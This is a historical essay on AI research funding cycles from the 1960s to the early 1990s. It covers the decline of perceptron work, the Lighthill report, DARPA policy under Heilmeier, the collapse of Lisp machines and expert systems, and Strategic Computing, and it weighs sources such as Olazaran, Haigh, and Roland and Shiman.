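Evidence in Mikel Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) suggests that the field's decline had several causes and began before Minsky and Papert's book. Olazaran, a sociologist, interviewed many of the researchers involved in 1989. Many people have attributed the decline to the book. DARPA's 1988 study of neural networks stated that the agency had largely abandoned the field after Minsky and Papert's criticism, and Minsky told a journalist in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book "put a stop to those".

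Researchers knew the limits of simple perceptrons by the early 1960s. A 1961 review illustrated those limits with exclusive-or, and noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function but that nobody had a general method for training them. Rosenblatt included training the earlier layers in a list of 15 unsolved problems he published in 1962.

Two of the three main American neural network groups had left the field by about 1966. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University repeatedly tried and failed to train networks with several layers. Widrow then found that the group's learning rule worked very well in antennas that could tune out interference. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate organisation, Charles Rosen's group ran out of money and ideas for its learning machine, Minos. The researchers hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them the LISP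 programming language, then started building Shakey, a mobile robot that used logic to plan its actions.

Only Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons in 1969, and he was already short of money. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI at the Navy's research office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared that year. Denicoff recalled that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA (now DARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. A Cornell colleague said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until recently, and blamed a new law that tied military research to military needs. Their accounts differ on both the amounts and the timing, but neither Denicoff nor the colleague blamed the book for Rosenblatt's lack of money. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident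 in 1971.

The book's arguments may still have done damage before 1969. Minsky had been making them at conferences since the late 1950s, and had been a consultant to the SRI group. Rosen recalled that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Papert later acknowledged that part of the motive was to stop money and effort going to neural networks. Olazaran calls the book a final push. He thinks Minsky and Papert's side won because it had ARPA's backing and close links with the digital computer, which was improving fast and suited step-by-step programs better than neural networks. In his view, the proofs did not compel anyone to abandon networks with several layers.

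That last point is logically sound, but Olazaran's own interviews suggest that the technical problem mattered more than he allows. Widrow said he stopped because he could not find a way to train the extra layers. Rosen called this the most critical problem and said everybody knew about it. These researchers would have had good reason to look elsewhere even if Minsky had never criticised them. On the other hand, in 1974 Paul Werbos described a version of the method that eventually worked, and few people took notice. A larger community might have put it to use sooner, though the computers of the time would have limited what the method could do.

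There is no good count of the field at its height. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert wrote of perhaps a hundred groups, but Minsky told Olazaran in an interview that there were maybe thousands of projects. The three groups were the most prominent, and the smaller ones may have had a different history.

### The work that continued under other names

Some researchers who left neural networks kept using the field's methods. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used adaptive filters, of the kind Widrow's group had helped develop, to remove echoes from long-distance telephone lines and send data faster. Widrow described the filter inside a modem as a neural network with one neuron. This work descended directly from a neural network project and was a commercial success, but a search for papers on AI or neural networks would probably miss most of it.

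Haigh makes a broader version of this point in Communications of the ACM. Drawing on the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, he argues that many researchers of the 1950s and 1960s had always thought of their field as pattern recognition, never as part of AI. Much of their work took place in engineering schools. When AI researchers narrowed their subject to programs that manipulate symbols by rules, they pushed neural networks out of most computer science departments and textbooks but had no power over electrical engineers. The neural network specialists Haigh met at Manchester University in the 1990s had trained in electrical engineering and physics.

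The downturn was therefore only partly a change of labels. The people who wanted to build large, general learning machines lost their funding, and adaptive filters were no substitute for such machines.

### Neurons against symbols

*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) is the most ambitious attempt to chart the rivalry between neural networks and symbolic AI, the approach that represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. It uses two collections of papers from Web of Science, a database of academic publications. A search for terms such as "perceptron", "backprop" and "deep learning" returned 106,278 papers on neural networks, and a search for terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "LISP" returned 65,522 papers on symbolic AI.

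They then counted the publications that each collection cites and plotted the ratio of the two counts from 1935 to 2005. The dates are presumably those of the cited works, since the curve starts decades before most of these terms existed. If so, the point for 1960 shows whether later neural network papers cite more or fewer works from about that year than later papers on symbolic AI do.

Neural networks lead at first, in the years of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Symbolic AI gradually overtakes them from the early 1960s and stays ahead until the early 1990s. Neural networks are clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s. The shift to symbolic AI therefore began well before 1969, which is consistent with the interviews.

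The curve is better evidence of which approach was dominant than of whether either was growing or shrinking. It would fall if neural network research grew by 5 per cent a year and symbolic AI by 20, just as it would if neural network research were collapsing. Cardon and colleagues divide both numbers by the total number of papers in the database, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. They also plot each collection separately, but those charts still measure which older works later authors chose to cite.

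Neither search includes "pattern recognition" or "adaptive filter", so most of the engineers are missing. "Minimax" was meant to catch game-playing programs but is also a common term in statistics. The authors ran the searches in February 2018, several years into the deep learning boom, so the neural network collection contains many recent papers. These would naturally cite the forerunners of their own methods, which could exaggerate the importance of neural networks in the 1990s.

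The article's curve puts neural networks ahead from the mid-1990s, but its text describes 1995 to 2007 as lean years, when support was rare and conferences rejected papers. In it, one computer vision researcher says that only five laboratories in the world could get the networks to work. Both accounts could be true if engineers were publishing many routine applications while the people trying to improve the methods struggled. But a historian who used this curve to date booms and winters would miss a slump that people in the field remember.

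A second chart in the article is easier to interpret. It shows the 100 authors cited most in 27,656 papers that mention "artificial intelligence", with links between those often cited together. A standard clustering algorithm splits them into two groups, with the pioneers of neural networks in one and the founders of symbolic AI in the other. Researchers in the two traditions evidently drew on different literatures, and there is no obvious reason why both traditions should have prospered and declined at the same times.

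### The revival of 1986

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* that popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers, which others had found earlier. In older networks a unit either fired or did not, so a small change to an early weight usually had no effect on the output and did not show which way to adjust it. Backpropagation uses units whose output varies smoothly. The program runs an example through the network and measures the error at the end. It then works backwards through the layers, using calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would alter the error. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats with more examples. A network trained this way can learn exclusive-or.

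Attendance at meetings on neural networks rose very quickly, according to figures that Olazaran collected.

| Year | Meeting | People attending |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Santa Barbara workshop | 60 |
| 1986 | Snowbird workshop | 160 |
| 1987 | First International Conference on Neural Networks | 1,500 |
| 1988 | Second International Conference on Neural Networks | 2,200 |

The workshops and the conferences had different organisers, and the 1986 workshop turned people away for lack of space, so part of the jump in 1987 was due to a bigger venue. Two MIT researchers, Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere, used a database of 2,740 abstracts to estimate that the number of people in the field grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Olazaran reports this as growth of 60 per cent, which can't be the annual rate because a sixfold rise in two years is about 145 per cent a year.

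Many of these people had done research before. In Rappa and Debackere's survey of 700 neural network researchers in 1990, 34 per cent came from electrical engineering, 19 per cent from physical science and 18 per cent from computer science. Widrow was one of those who came back. When a speaker at the Snowbird meeting mentioned Widrow's work from the 1960s, Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody recognised him. Relabelling had made the 1960s slump look deeper than it was, and it probably also made this boom look bigger.

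Interest in neural networks rose just as the rest of AI declined. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and then fell sharply, while the market for expert systems collapsed. In October 1987, DARPA began a study of neural networks, directed by Widrow. The study led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme, and the DARPA manager who sponsored it said the technology was more important than the atom bomb.

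DARPA approved $33 million for 28 months, or about $14 million a year, compared with about $49 million a year in the proposal. The agency's deputy director of research admitted that there was no theoretical assurance that large networks would succeed where small ones had shown only modest results, and called the programme a gamble. The programme was intended partly to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other methods on tasks such as recognising speech. By 1989 most other big American funding agencies, the European Community and several European governments had their own neural network programmes.

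### One cycle or several?

These histories are hard to fit into a single cycle for all of AI. Machine translation and neural networks lost support in the United States during the 1960s, when symbolic AI was becoming established. Neural networks later grew rapidly as expert systems declined. If "AI" means all of these approaches, the dates of its winters depend on which approach a historian follows.

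Some of these opposite movements occurred because the approaches competed for the same people and money. The SRI group lost its funding for a learning machine and then won ARPA's support for a robot that reasoned with symbols. The laboratory had moved from neural networks to symbolic AI, but it was still doing AI research, so a count of all AI papers would barely show the change. Competition also makes it unsafe to treat each downturn as a separate judgment on AI, since a sponsor may drop one approach because another looks more promising.

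The branches weren't completely independent, though, and doubts about one approach sometimes made it harder to get money for another. Rosen said it took up to two years to persuade ARPA to fund Shakey, partly because some people there disliked the group's background in perceptrons. In 1988 a trade journalist attributed DARPA's caution about neural networks to the $500 million it had already put into AI over ten years. Cardon and colleagues go further and argue that the end of funding for machine translation set off a cascade of cuts across AI. That seems too strong, because the Shakey project began in 1966 and ARPA kept funding it for years after the ALPAC report.

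People who use the hype cycle to predict another bust can add several failures to the usual two, including the lean years of neural networks after 1995. But in most of these cases one approach failed while another was growing, so they are weak evidence that work on AI as a whole tends to stop. They may also be a poor guide to a bust today. Most systems now sold as AI use neural networks, as Haigh notes, and that includes systems for translation. If sponsors lost faith in neural networks now, no rival approach of similar size would be ready to take over the funding and researchers, as symbolic AI did in the 1960s.

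## The 1970s: budgets cut in Britain and the United States while the field grew

Accounts of the first AI winter usually cite a critical report in Britain and new restrictions on military research in the United States. Both cost some AI researchers their funding, but membership of the main American AI society almost tripled in the five years after the British report. Separating funding from the number of people in the field, and AI funding from the larger budgets that contained it, helps explain how the field could grow despite the cuts.

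### Why the Science Research Council wanted a report

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI grants and wanted help judging them (Lam, *Lighthill 17 years on*, 1990). Its chairman, Brian Flowers, turned to James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on the sound that moving air makes. Lighthill wrote in *Lighthill Report* (1972) that Flowers wanted someone from outside the field with experience of research that crossed disciplines. Lighthill promised only to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading.

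Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to reconstruct how he produced his report. Lighthill charged £491.40 for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day, and named about 50 people he had consulted, including Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford. Agar also found that the council guided Lighthill early on, so the report was less independent than it appeared. Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, writes that its purpose was to justify ending support for Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh University, the most important AI centre in Britain.

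These accounts are compatible, since a council with too many applications needs reasons to refuse some. But if Haigh is right, the council was already inclined to stop paying for Michie's work, and Lighthill supplied the arguments. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, thought that other university departments with heavy teaching duties resented Michie's group for its publicity and its concentration on research.

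### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories.

| Category | What it covered | Lighthill's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Practical tasks such as reading print, translating and recognising speech | Good progress with printed characters; translation and speech recognition had disappointed |
| B: bridge activity, largely building robots | General work meant to join A and C into a single science of intelligence | The poorest results, and perhaps not a valid field at all |
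| C: computer-based studies of the central nervous system | Models of the brain and of behaviour | Worthwhile, though more for psychology than for computing |

He expected researchers to succeed where they knew a narrow subject in detail. Automation would draw on engineering and mathematics, studies of the brain on psychology and biology, and category B would gradually disappear. He was in effect advising the council to fund applications for specialised work but not for AI as a subject in its own right.

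Lighthill doubted general methods partly because a program that searches for a proof or a plan has to consider combinations of steps, and their number multiplies with each step. If there are ten choices at every step, a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead. He thought this "combinatorial explosion" had cancelled out most of the benefit of better computers in theorem proving. Haigh points out that theorists of the period were reaching a similar conclusion by showing that many of AI's standard problems belong to a class for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Lighthill praised SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for discussing and moving toy blocks in a simulated world, but added that "one swallow does not make a summer".

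Agar traces the criticisms to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. In 1982 Lighthill was still complaining that AI researchers wanted to dabble in neuroscience at the expense of British industry. This was an odd criticism of Michie, who liked large projects with goals that industry might share and had helped to start a company that sold his department's software. Lighthill's three categories were also close to Michie's own. In a 1965 report to the council, Michie had drawn computer science and the study of the brain as the two ends of a dumbbell, joined by a bridge. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his categories from that drawing, directly or indirectly.

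In 1973 the council published Lighthill's survey, with comments from four other scientists, as *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). British scientists were divided over it. Michie attacked it and was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and hasty. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with it. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, mostly agreed too, and objected only that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than its software. McCarthy, reviewing the debate from Stanford, rejected Lighthill's categories altogether and said that most AI researchers would "lose intellectual contact" with him at once.

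### What happened to British grants and to Edinburgh

Evidence of how much money British AI lost is thin. The Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) gives the standard account, that funding for basic AI research dried up quickly, and records that Longuet-Higgins resigned from Edinburgh in 1974. Lam, a former civil servant, describes a milder effect, writing that the report left a shadow over AI "as a unitary research area" during the 1970s and that the subject recovered in the early 1980s, mainly because of Japan's Fifth Generation project.

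Lam also suggests how one mathematician's opinion could have had so much effect. Lam had served on a government research board and a jury in the same period, and found that they behaved alike. The members were honest and well-meaning, but they had no view of their own on a hard question and were grateful to anyone who offered a strong one. He thought the report's reputation mattered most to the great majority who had never read it. Without the report, he thought, decisions about AI would have been somewhat random, not consistently for or against the field.

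Lighthill, by contrast, wrote to the council in 1982 that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He was defending his own record, but there is some independent evidence that the Edinburgh laboratory survived, though it needed money. In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI and recommended strengthening Edinburgh with a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities".

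British AI was also small and concentrated. Agar cites a comment from the same period that mentions a single postgraduate course, at Edinburgh. When one centre dominates, a dispute over one professor's programme can look like the collapse of a discipline, and may come close to being one. Support for general-purpose AI and robotics probably fell sharply, but the size of the fall in all British AI research will remain unknown until someone assembles the council's AI grants year by year, in constant pounds, including those made under headings such as engineering and psychology.

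### Congress, Heilmeier and relevance to the military

American restrictions began before the Lighthill report. In November 1969 Congress passed a defence bill containing an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, describes the amendment as a ban on basic research by the Defense Department. The National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* describes a narrower rule, under which the department could support basic research only if it was of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. In 1972 Congress added "Defense" to the name of the Advanced Research Projects Agency, making it DARPA.

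Haigh dates Mansfield's restriction on military research to 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, but it came earlier, so the two were not parts of a single reaction against AI. Mansfield wanted to limit the Pentagon's power after its failures in Vietnam, and the restriction applied to research in every subject.

At first the amendment seems to have changed paperwork at least as much as research. Larry Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office from 1969, recalled having to add development work to balance the research. He also said that submissions to Congress on AI emphasised its possible impact and left out the theory. Some of the move from "basic" to "applied" research was therefore probably relabelling, with researchers still calling their work AI but describing it as more practical.

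George Heilmeier, an engineer who became DARPA's director in 1975, was harder to satisfy. He asked the same six questions of every proposal:

- What are the limitations of current practice?
- What is the state of the technology?
- What is new about the idea?
- How would anyone measure success?
- What are the milestones along the way?
- How will the director know that the project is making progress?

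Few grant applicants today would be surprised by such questions, but AI researchers were not used to them. In the 1960s J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of the computing office, helped develop MIT's proposal for Project MAC, apparently reviewed it alone, and later returned to MIT to direct the project. By Heilmeier's account, when he began asking for deliverables, a delegation of AI researchers told him that his job was to get money to good people without asking questions. He thought they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon".

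Heilmeier supported some AI work, including a simulated naval command centre and computers built to run the LISP programming language, but he judged many AI projects too unfocused to fund, and cut basic research. Licklider, who had come back to run the computing office, left in August 1975. By custom Licklider would have chosen his successor, but Heilmeier appointed an Army colonel, David Russell, according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*. Russell had a doctorate in physics but little standing among AI researchers, who resisted him at first and eventually learned to work with him.

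According to the National Academies, Lighthill's criticisms led the US Defense Department to set up its own panel, which included some leading AI researchers and raised some of the same doubts. Heilmeier, then a senior official in the department, took note of the panel's findings. DARPA afterwards moved money out of robotics, which particularly hurt SRI, where Shakey had been built. This links the British report to a change in which projects DARPA funded, but not to a withdrawal from AI.

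### The end of the speech programme

The clearest American loss was the Speech Understanding Research programme. Roberts began it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a machine that could follow 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. An advisory board that included Licklider reduced the target to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, and Roberts intended to continue for another five. For comparison, Project MAC spent less than $800,000 a year on AI in the 1960s, about a third of its $2.3 million budget.

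The main contracts went to Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two other organisations. After five years, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had fully settled at the start how to test the systems, and researchers and DARPA's managers disagreed about the results. DARPA ended the programme instead of continuing it for a second five years. The programme may have failed partly because there was no agreed test, so Roland and Shiman's explanation that Heilmeier cut speech research because it had missed its benchmarks is too simple.

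DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984, but research continued in industry. James and Janet Baker, who had worked out a statistical method as students in the Carnegie Mellon group, joined IBM in 1975, where other researchers were also working on continuous speech. The Bakers later founded Dragon Systems, which sold one of the first dictation programs for general use. Lighthill had written in 1972 that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech were "wholly wasted". The Bakers' later products are evidence against this, though they took more than 20 years to appear.

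### Separating AI's money from the rest

Several figures quoted for American cuts cover much more than AI. DARPA's computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, also funded computer networks, graphics and other research, and DARPA as a whole funded many things besides computing.

| Measure | What it covers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's funding in constant dollars | The whole agency | Fell steadily from 1970 to 1976; still below its 1970 level in 1979 |
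| The computing office's total budget | All its computing research | Stagnant under Heilmeier, 1975 to 1977 |
| Basic research as a share of that budget | All its computing research | From about 60% in the early 1970s to 42% in fiscal 1980 |
| Speech programme | AI | $3 million a year for five years, then no follow-on |
| DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford | AI | Did not "even diminish much" |

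The agency-wide fall is weak evidence about AI funding, because DARPA could have cut only AI or only other subjects. The office's figures are more informative but still combine AI with networking, which did well in this period. Robert Kahn, who managed much of the networking research, easily justified it to Heilmeier because the armed forces were already using the results.

If the office's total budget had kept pace with prices, the fall in basic research's share from 60 to 42 per cent would have cut its funding by 30 per cent and increased funding for applied research by 45 per cent. AI researchers willing to build something for the Navy could then have had more money than before, while those who wanted to study reasoning in general would have had less. Because the total stagnated while prices rose, both groups would have had less in real terms than this calculation suggests.

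The best evidence against a collapse is the statement in the National Academies' study that AI funding for the three leading universities hardly fell. The study drew on interviews with several heads of AI centres, who had good reason to remember any cuts. But the statement comes without yearly amounts or clear dates, and it may not allow for inflation. If prices rose by 7 per cent a year, grants that stayed level in dollars from 1973 would have bought a third less by 1979.

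Military money was also becoming less important to computing in general. According to Roland and Shiman, the federal government, including civilian agencies, paid for about two-thirds of American computing research in the 1950s, a quarter when Heilmeier arrived and 15 per cent by 1979. The growth of the computer industry explains part of the change, but it did not help AI researchers much because companies mostly paid for a different kind of research.

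### The case that there was no first winter

Haigh's argument starts with the membership of SIGART, the ACM's AI group. The group had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew by about 23 per cent a year over those five years, the period most accounts treat as the worst of the first winter, compared with 19 per cent a year from 1969 to 1973.

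Computing as a whole was also growing, but much more slowly. The ACM's total membership rose by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978, or under 5 per cent a year. In 1978, one ACM member in 11 belonged to SIGART, which implies a total of about 38,500 members that year and at least 25,700 in 1969. SIGART's share of the ACM's membership therefore nearly quadrupled in nine years, from no more than about one in 41 to one in 11.

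Haigh cites two other signs that the field was healthy. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the 1977 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. In Google's count of phrases in books, "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980, while "automata" and "cybernetics" became less common.

The conference figure is a single data point, so it can't show whether the field grew after 1973. The journalist and historian Pamela McCorduck compared it with the ten pioneers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which shows only that the field had grown over two decades. She also noted that MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon dominated the meeting, and that other laboratories were less well represented than one might expect. Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon and two former students gave three of the nine invited papers, and Minsky and McCarthy gave one each. The laboratories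 that Heilmeier is said to have ruined were still leading the field two years into his directorship.

Book mentions are even weaker evidence. By Haigh's account, their growth stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period historians usually call a golden age, when ARPA funding was generous. Mentions could therefore also rise while money was short. Some of the rise may come from writers who would once have said "cybernetics". Books attacking AI also added to the count.

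The membership figures are much harder to dismiss, but they measure interest more directly than research, since joining a society is easy. Still, the number of researchers in the group could have fallen between 1973 and 1978 only if their share of its members dropped by more than about 65 per cent. Suppose 600 of the 1,241 members in 1973, or 48 per cent, did AI research. Their number would have fallen only if they made up less than 17 per cent of members in 1978. That is possible if many people who did no AI research joined, but a large fall in the number of researchers would require an even bigger drop in their share.

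AI's share of computer science papers roughly halved between 1970 and 1980, while its share of ACM members nearly quadrupled. Thin records from 1970 may explain part of this discrepancy. The rest could be explained if most newcomers read about AI rather than published on it, while researchers in databases, networking and other new specialities published at a faster rate. Haigh suspected that counts of researchers, students and papers would all show steady growth, and presented the membership figures as a first step towards testing this. The number of AI papers may well have grown steadily, as he suspected, even though their share of computer science papers fell.

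Haigh also describes AI losing ground in the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Four of the first ten winners were AI specialists, but after Simon and Allen Newell shared the award in 1975, AI researchers did not win another for 19 years, while theorists of computation won nine. The gap suggests that other computer scientists came to regard theory, rather than AI, as the most prestigious part of their subject. It can't date AI's decline precisely, because awards come years after the work they honour.

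### Boom and cuts in the same laboratories

Nilsson dates the start of the "boomtimes" to around 1975, the year Heilmeier took over. He had experienced the earlier trouble himself. He and ten other American researchers signed a letter to Flowers in 1973, after Lighthill's report, and his own institute lost robotics money. We would therefore expect him to remember a general bust if there had been one.

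Work at Stanford helps to explain his view. In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the philosopher Bruce Buchanan began DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from chemical measurements. It took almost ten years to develop and came to rival expert chemists on certain classes of compounds. A second Stanford program, MYCIN, developed between 1972 and 1980, helped doctors to diagnose blood infections. Its builders kept the medical rules separate from the code that applied them, so other people could replace them with rules about another subject. This was the beginning of the expert systems industry, and nearly all of the work on MYCIN took place during the supposed winter.

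The leading laboratories may nonetheless have suffered, because they received most of the money. Haigh reports that ARPA in the 1960s was said to spend more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. A modest cut to that funding could outweigh the gain of 2,000 SIGART members, few of whom brought any research money. Those laboratories also did most of the long-term work that no company would pay for, and trained the next generation of researchers. Telepolis argues that universities received a smaller share of ARPA's budget after Licklider left, and that the agency therefore did less to produce new leaders in computer science. Roland and Shiman call these years an "AI Autumn", and add that by all accounts Heilmeier's demands led to some useful reforms.

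For the United States, "autumn" fits the evidence better than "winter". Basic research lost funding, robotics and speech lost sponsors, and AI probably fell behind other branches of computer science in papers and prestige. But the number of people interested in AI grew quickly, and the applied work that DARPA now preferred led to the field's first commercial products. Only Britain could serve as a 1970s precedent for AI research coming to a halt. The evidence of a contraction is stronger there, but nobody has measured the contraction well.

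DARPA's retreat from basic research was also fairly short. Kahn took over the computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. The budget rose from a low that year to $82 million in 1982. Federal support for mathematics and computer science, in constant dollars, also returned in 1982 to the level it had last reached in 1967.

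## The expert systems collapse after 1987: companies and public money

By 1982 American companies had started buying expert systems. Ten years later, almost every firm that built special computers for AI had left the business, and DARPA had shifted its focus from AI to faster computers. Even Haigh, who rejects the idea of a first AI winter, says this one was real. Company accounts support that view better than federal budgets do, because federal spending on AI was still rising when sales of AI computers began to fall.

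### How an expert system worked

An expert system consists of a list of if–then rules about a narrow subject and a general program, the inference engine, that applies them. Suppose a system for checking computer orders has one rule that adds a controller to any order with a disk drive but no controller, and another that adds a second cabinet if the first is full. The engine compares the rules with the facts of the order, carries out one that fits, adds the result to the facts, and repeats until no rule applies. Adding the controller may fill the cabinet and so trigger the second rule, although nobody wrote a rule connecting disk drives with cabinets.

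The rules came from interviews with specialists. A "knowledge engineer" drafted them and ran them on test cases, as Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, whose Stanford group had built DENDRAL and MYCIN, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional. Companies hoped to save on scarce specialists, or to keep the knowledge of employees about to leave.

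The standard success story was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned a customer's requirements for a VAX computer into a list of parts that would work together. The first version had 480 rules. XCON replaced a long process of review and testing and cut delivery times by months. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

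By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, which is only a guess, the total was $5.9 million, or about 15 per cent of the savings DEC claimed. DEC could easily have found the systems worth maintaining. But a company that saved a tenth as much and needed half as many staff would have spent about $3 million a year to save $4 million, before paying for the software.

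### The rise and fall of Lisp machines

Most American AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language for manipulating symbols and lists, but it ran poorly on the computers of the 1970s. *Symbolics, Inc*, a student history written at MIT by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, gives an example from the thesis of Tom Knight, who helped design a computer specially for Lisp. A short program for calculating factorials took 576 bits on the PDP-10, a common laboratory computer, and 160 bits on Knight's machine. The PDP-10 also had too little addressable memory for large AI programs.

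Members of MIT's AI laboratory founded Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) in 1980 to sell Lisp machines, and Texas Instruments and Xerox later entered the market. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis based on press archives and more than twenty interviews, puts the market at $85 million in 1985 and $200 million in 1986. Symbolics had 58 per cent of it in 1986, LMI 13 per cent, Texas Instruments 12 per cent and Xerox 9 per cent. The 1986 figure comes from an August 1986 trade magazine, so it was partly a forecast. It is still plausible, because Symbolics took in $114 million that fiscal year, close to the $116 million that a 58 per cent share implies.

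Symbolics' revenue then fell, as the figures from Graylin and colleagues show.

| Fiscal year | Products ($ million) | Services ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Product sales dropped by 45 per cent in two years, and growth in training and consulting made up for little more than a quarter of the loss. The number of machines sold probably fell less steeply, because prices were also falling. According to Phillips, the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in the six years to 1987.

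LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, which probably hurt its competitor Texas Instruments too. Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately* reports that the company's AI and industrial automation business lost money that year, partly because a major customer, presumably LMI, had gone bankrupt. Xerox turned its AI unit into a separate company in 1988 and closed it in 1989, and Texas Instruments stopped making its Lisp machine in 1991. In *The Lisp Machine*, Withington (1991), writing from inside Symbolics, called rumours of the machine's death "greatly exaggerated" 18 months before Symbolics filed for bankruptcy.

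### What became of the software companies

The companies that sold expert system software did better than the hardware makers, though they achieved little of what they had first hoped. There is no reliable count of how many started or failed. Peter Hart, who co-founded one in 1983, recalled that new ones seemed to appear every week. Of the 13 AI firms Phillips followed, 12 were in business in the 1980s. By 1999, three of those 12 had gone bankrupt (LMI, Symbolics and the software firm Palladian), three had become part of larger companies, and six were still independent. These were well-known firms, some with shareholders such as General Motors and Ford, so the average start-up probably did worse.

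The surviving companies mostly stopped selling their products as AI. The company Inference moved into software for online customer service, and Neuron Data sold "business rules". Phillips took her title from an industry remark that once a program worked, nobody called it AI. The National Academies cite a 1997 estimate that the North American market for expert systems was worth about $250 million a year, with more than 12,000 stand-alone systems in use. Without a comparable figure for the mid-1980s, we can't tell whether the market had shrunk, but it clearly hadn't disappeared.

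### Strategic Computing: the plan and the money

In 1983 DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme, which would pay for better chips, parallel computers (machines with many processors working at once) and AI software, and combine them into intelligent machines. According to the Good Science Project, which writes about research funding, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would not pay for something as vague as a "technology base", so he promised three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. Robert Kahn, who had conceived the programme, thought it unwise to promise particular products from such uncertain research.

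Roland and Shiman give enough figures to compare the plan with what DARPA received.

| Fiscal year | Original plan ($ million) | Actual spending or allocation ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68.2 |
| 1986 | 150 | 116 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102.3 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 (115 in DARPA's annual report) |
| 1990 | 150 | Under 100 |

From 1985 to 1988 the programme got about three-quarters of the planned amount, mainly for reasons other than doubts about AI. In 1985 DARPA transferred some research on chip materials to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. In 1986 Congress's efforts to cut the federal deficit reduced the DARPA computing office's budget for new computer architectures from nearly $40 million to under $25 million. The office's AI budget of $21.5 million fell by less than a tenth, then rose to $22.9 million in 1987.

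The cuts aimed at AI came after Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over the office in late 1987. Schwartz thought AI lacked the basic ideas it needed and that more money would not produce them. "You are not going to row to the moon," he said. Roland and Shiman report that the office's combined budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. Some of these figures are projections from internal reviews, not final accounts.

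Even after a severe cut of a third in two years, the $31 million was more than twice the $14 million a year that DARPA had spent on AI before Strategic Computing, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same work. Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official who at first pressed for deeper cuts, later restored much of the basic AI funding for 1991.

DARPA spent $1.0 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, almost exactly what it had committed to spend over ten years, so the total shows no collapse. By the end, though, DARPA had largely given up on building intelligent machines, and the programme was mainly about fast parallel computers.

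### What the three applications achieved

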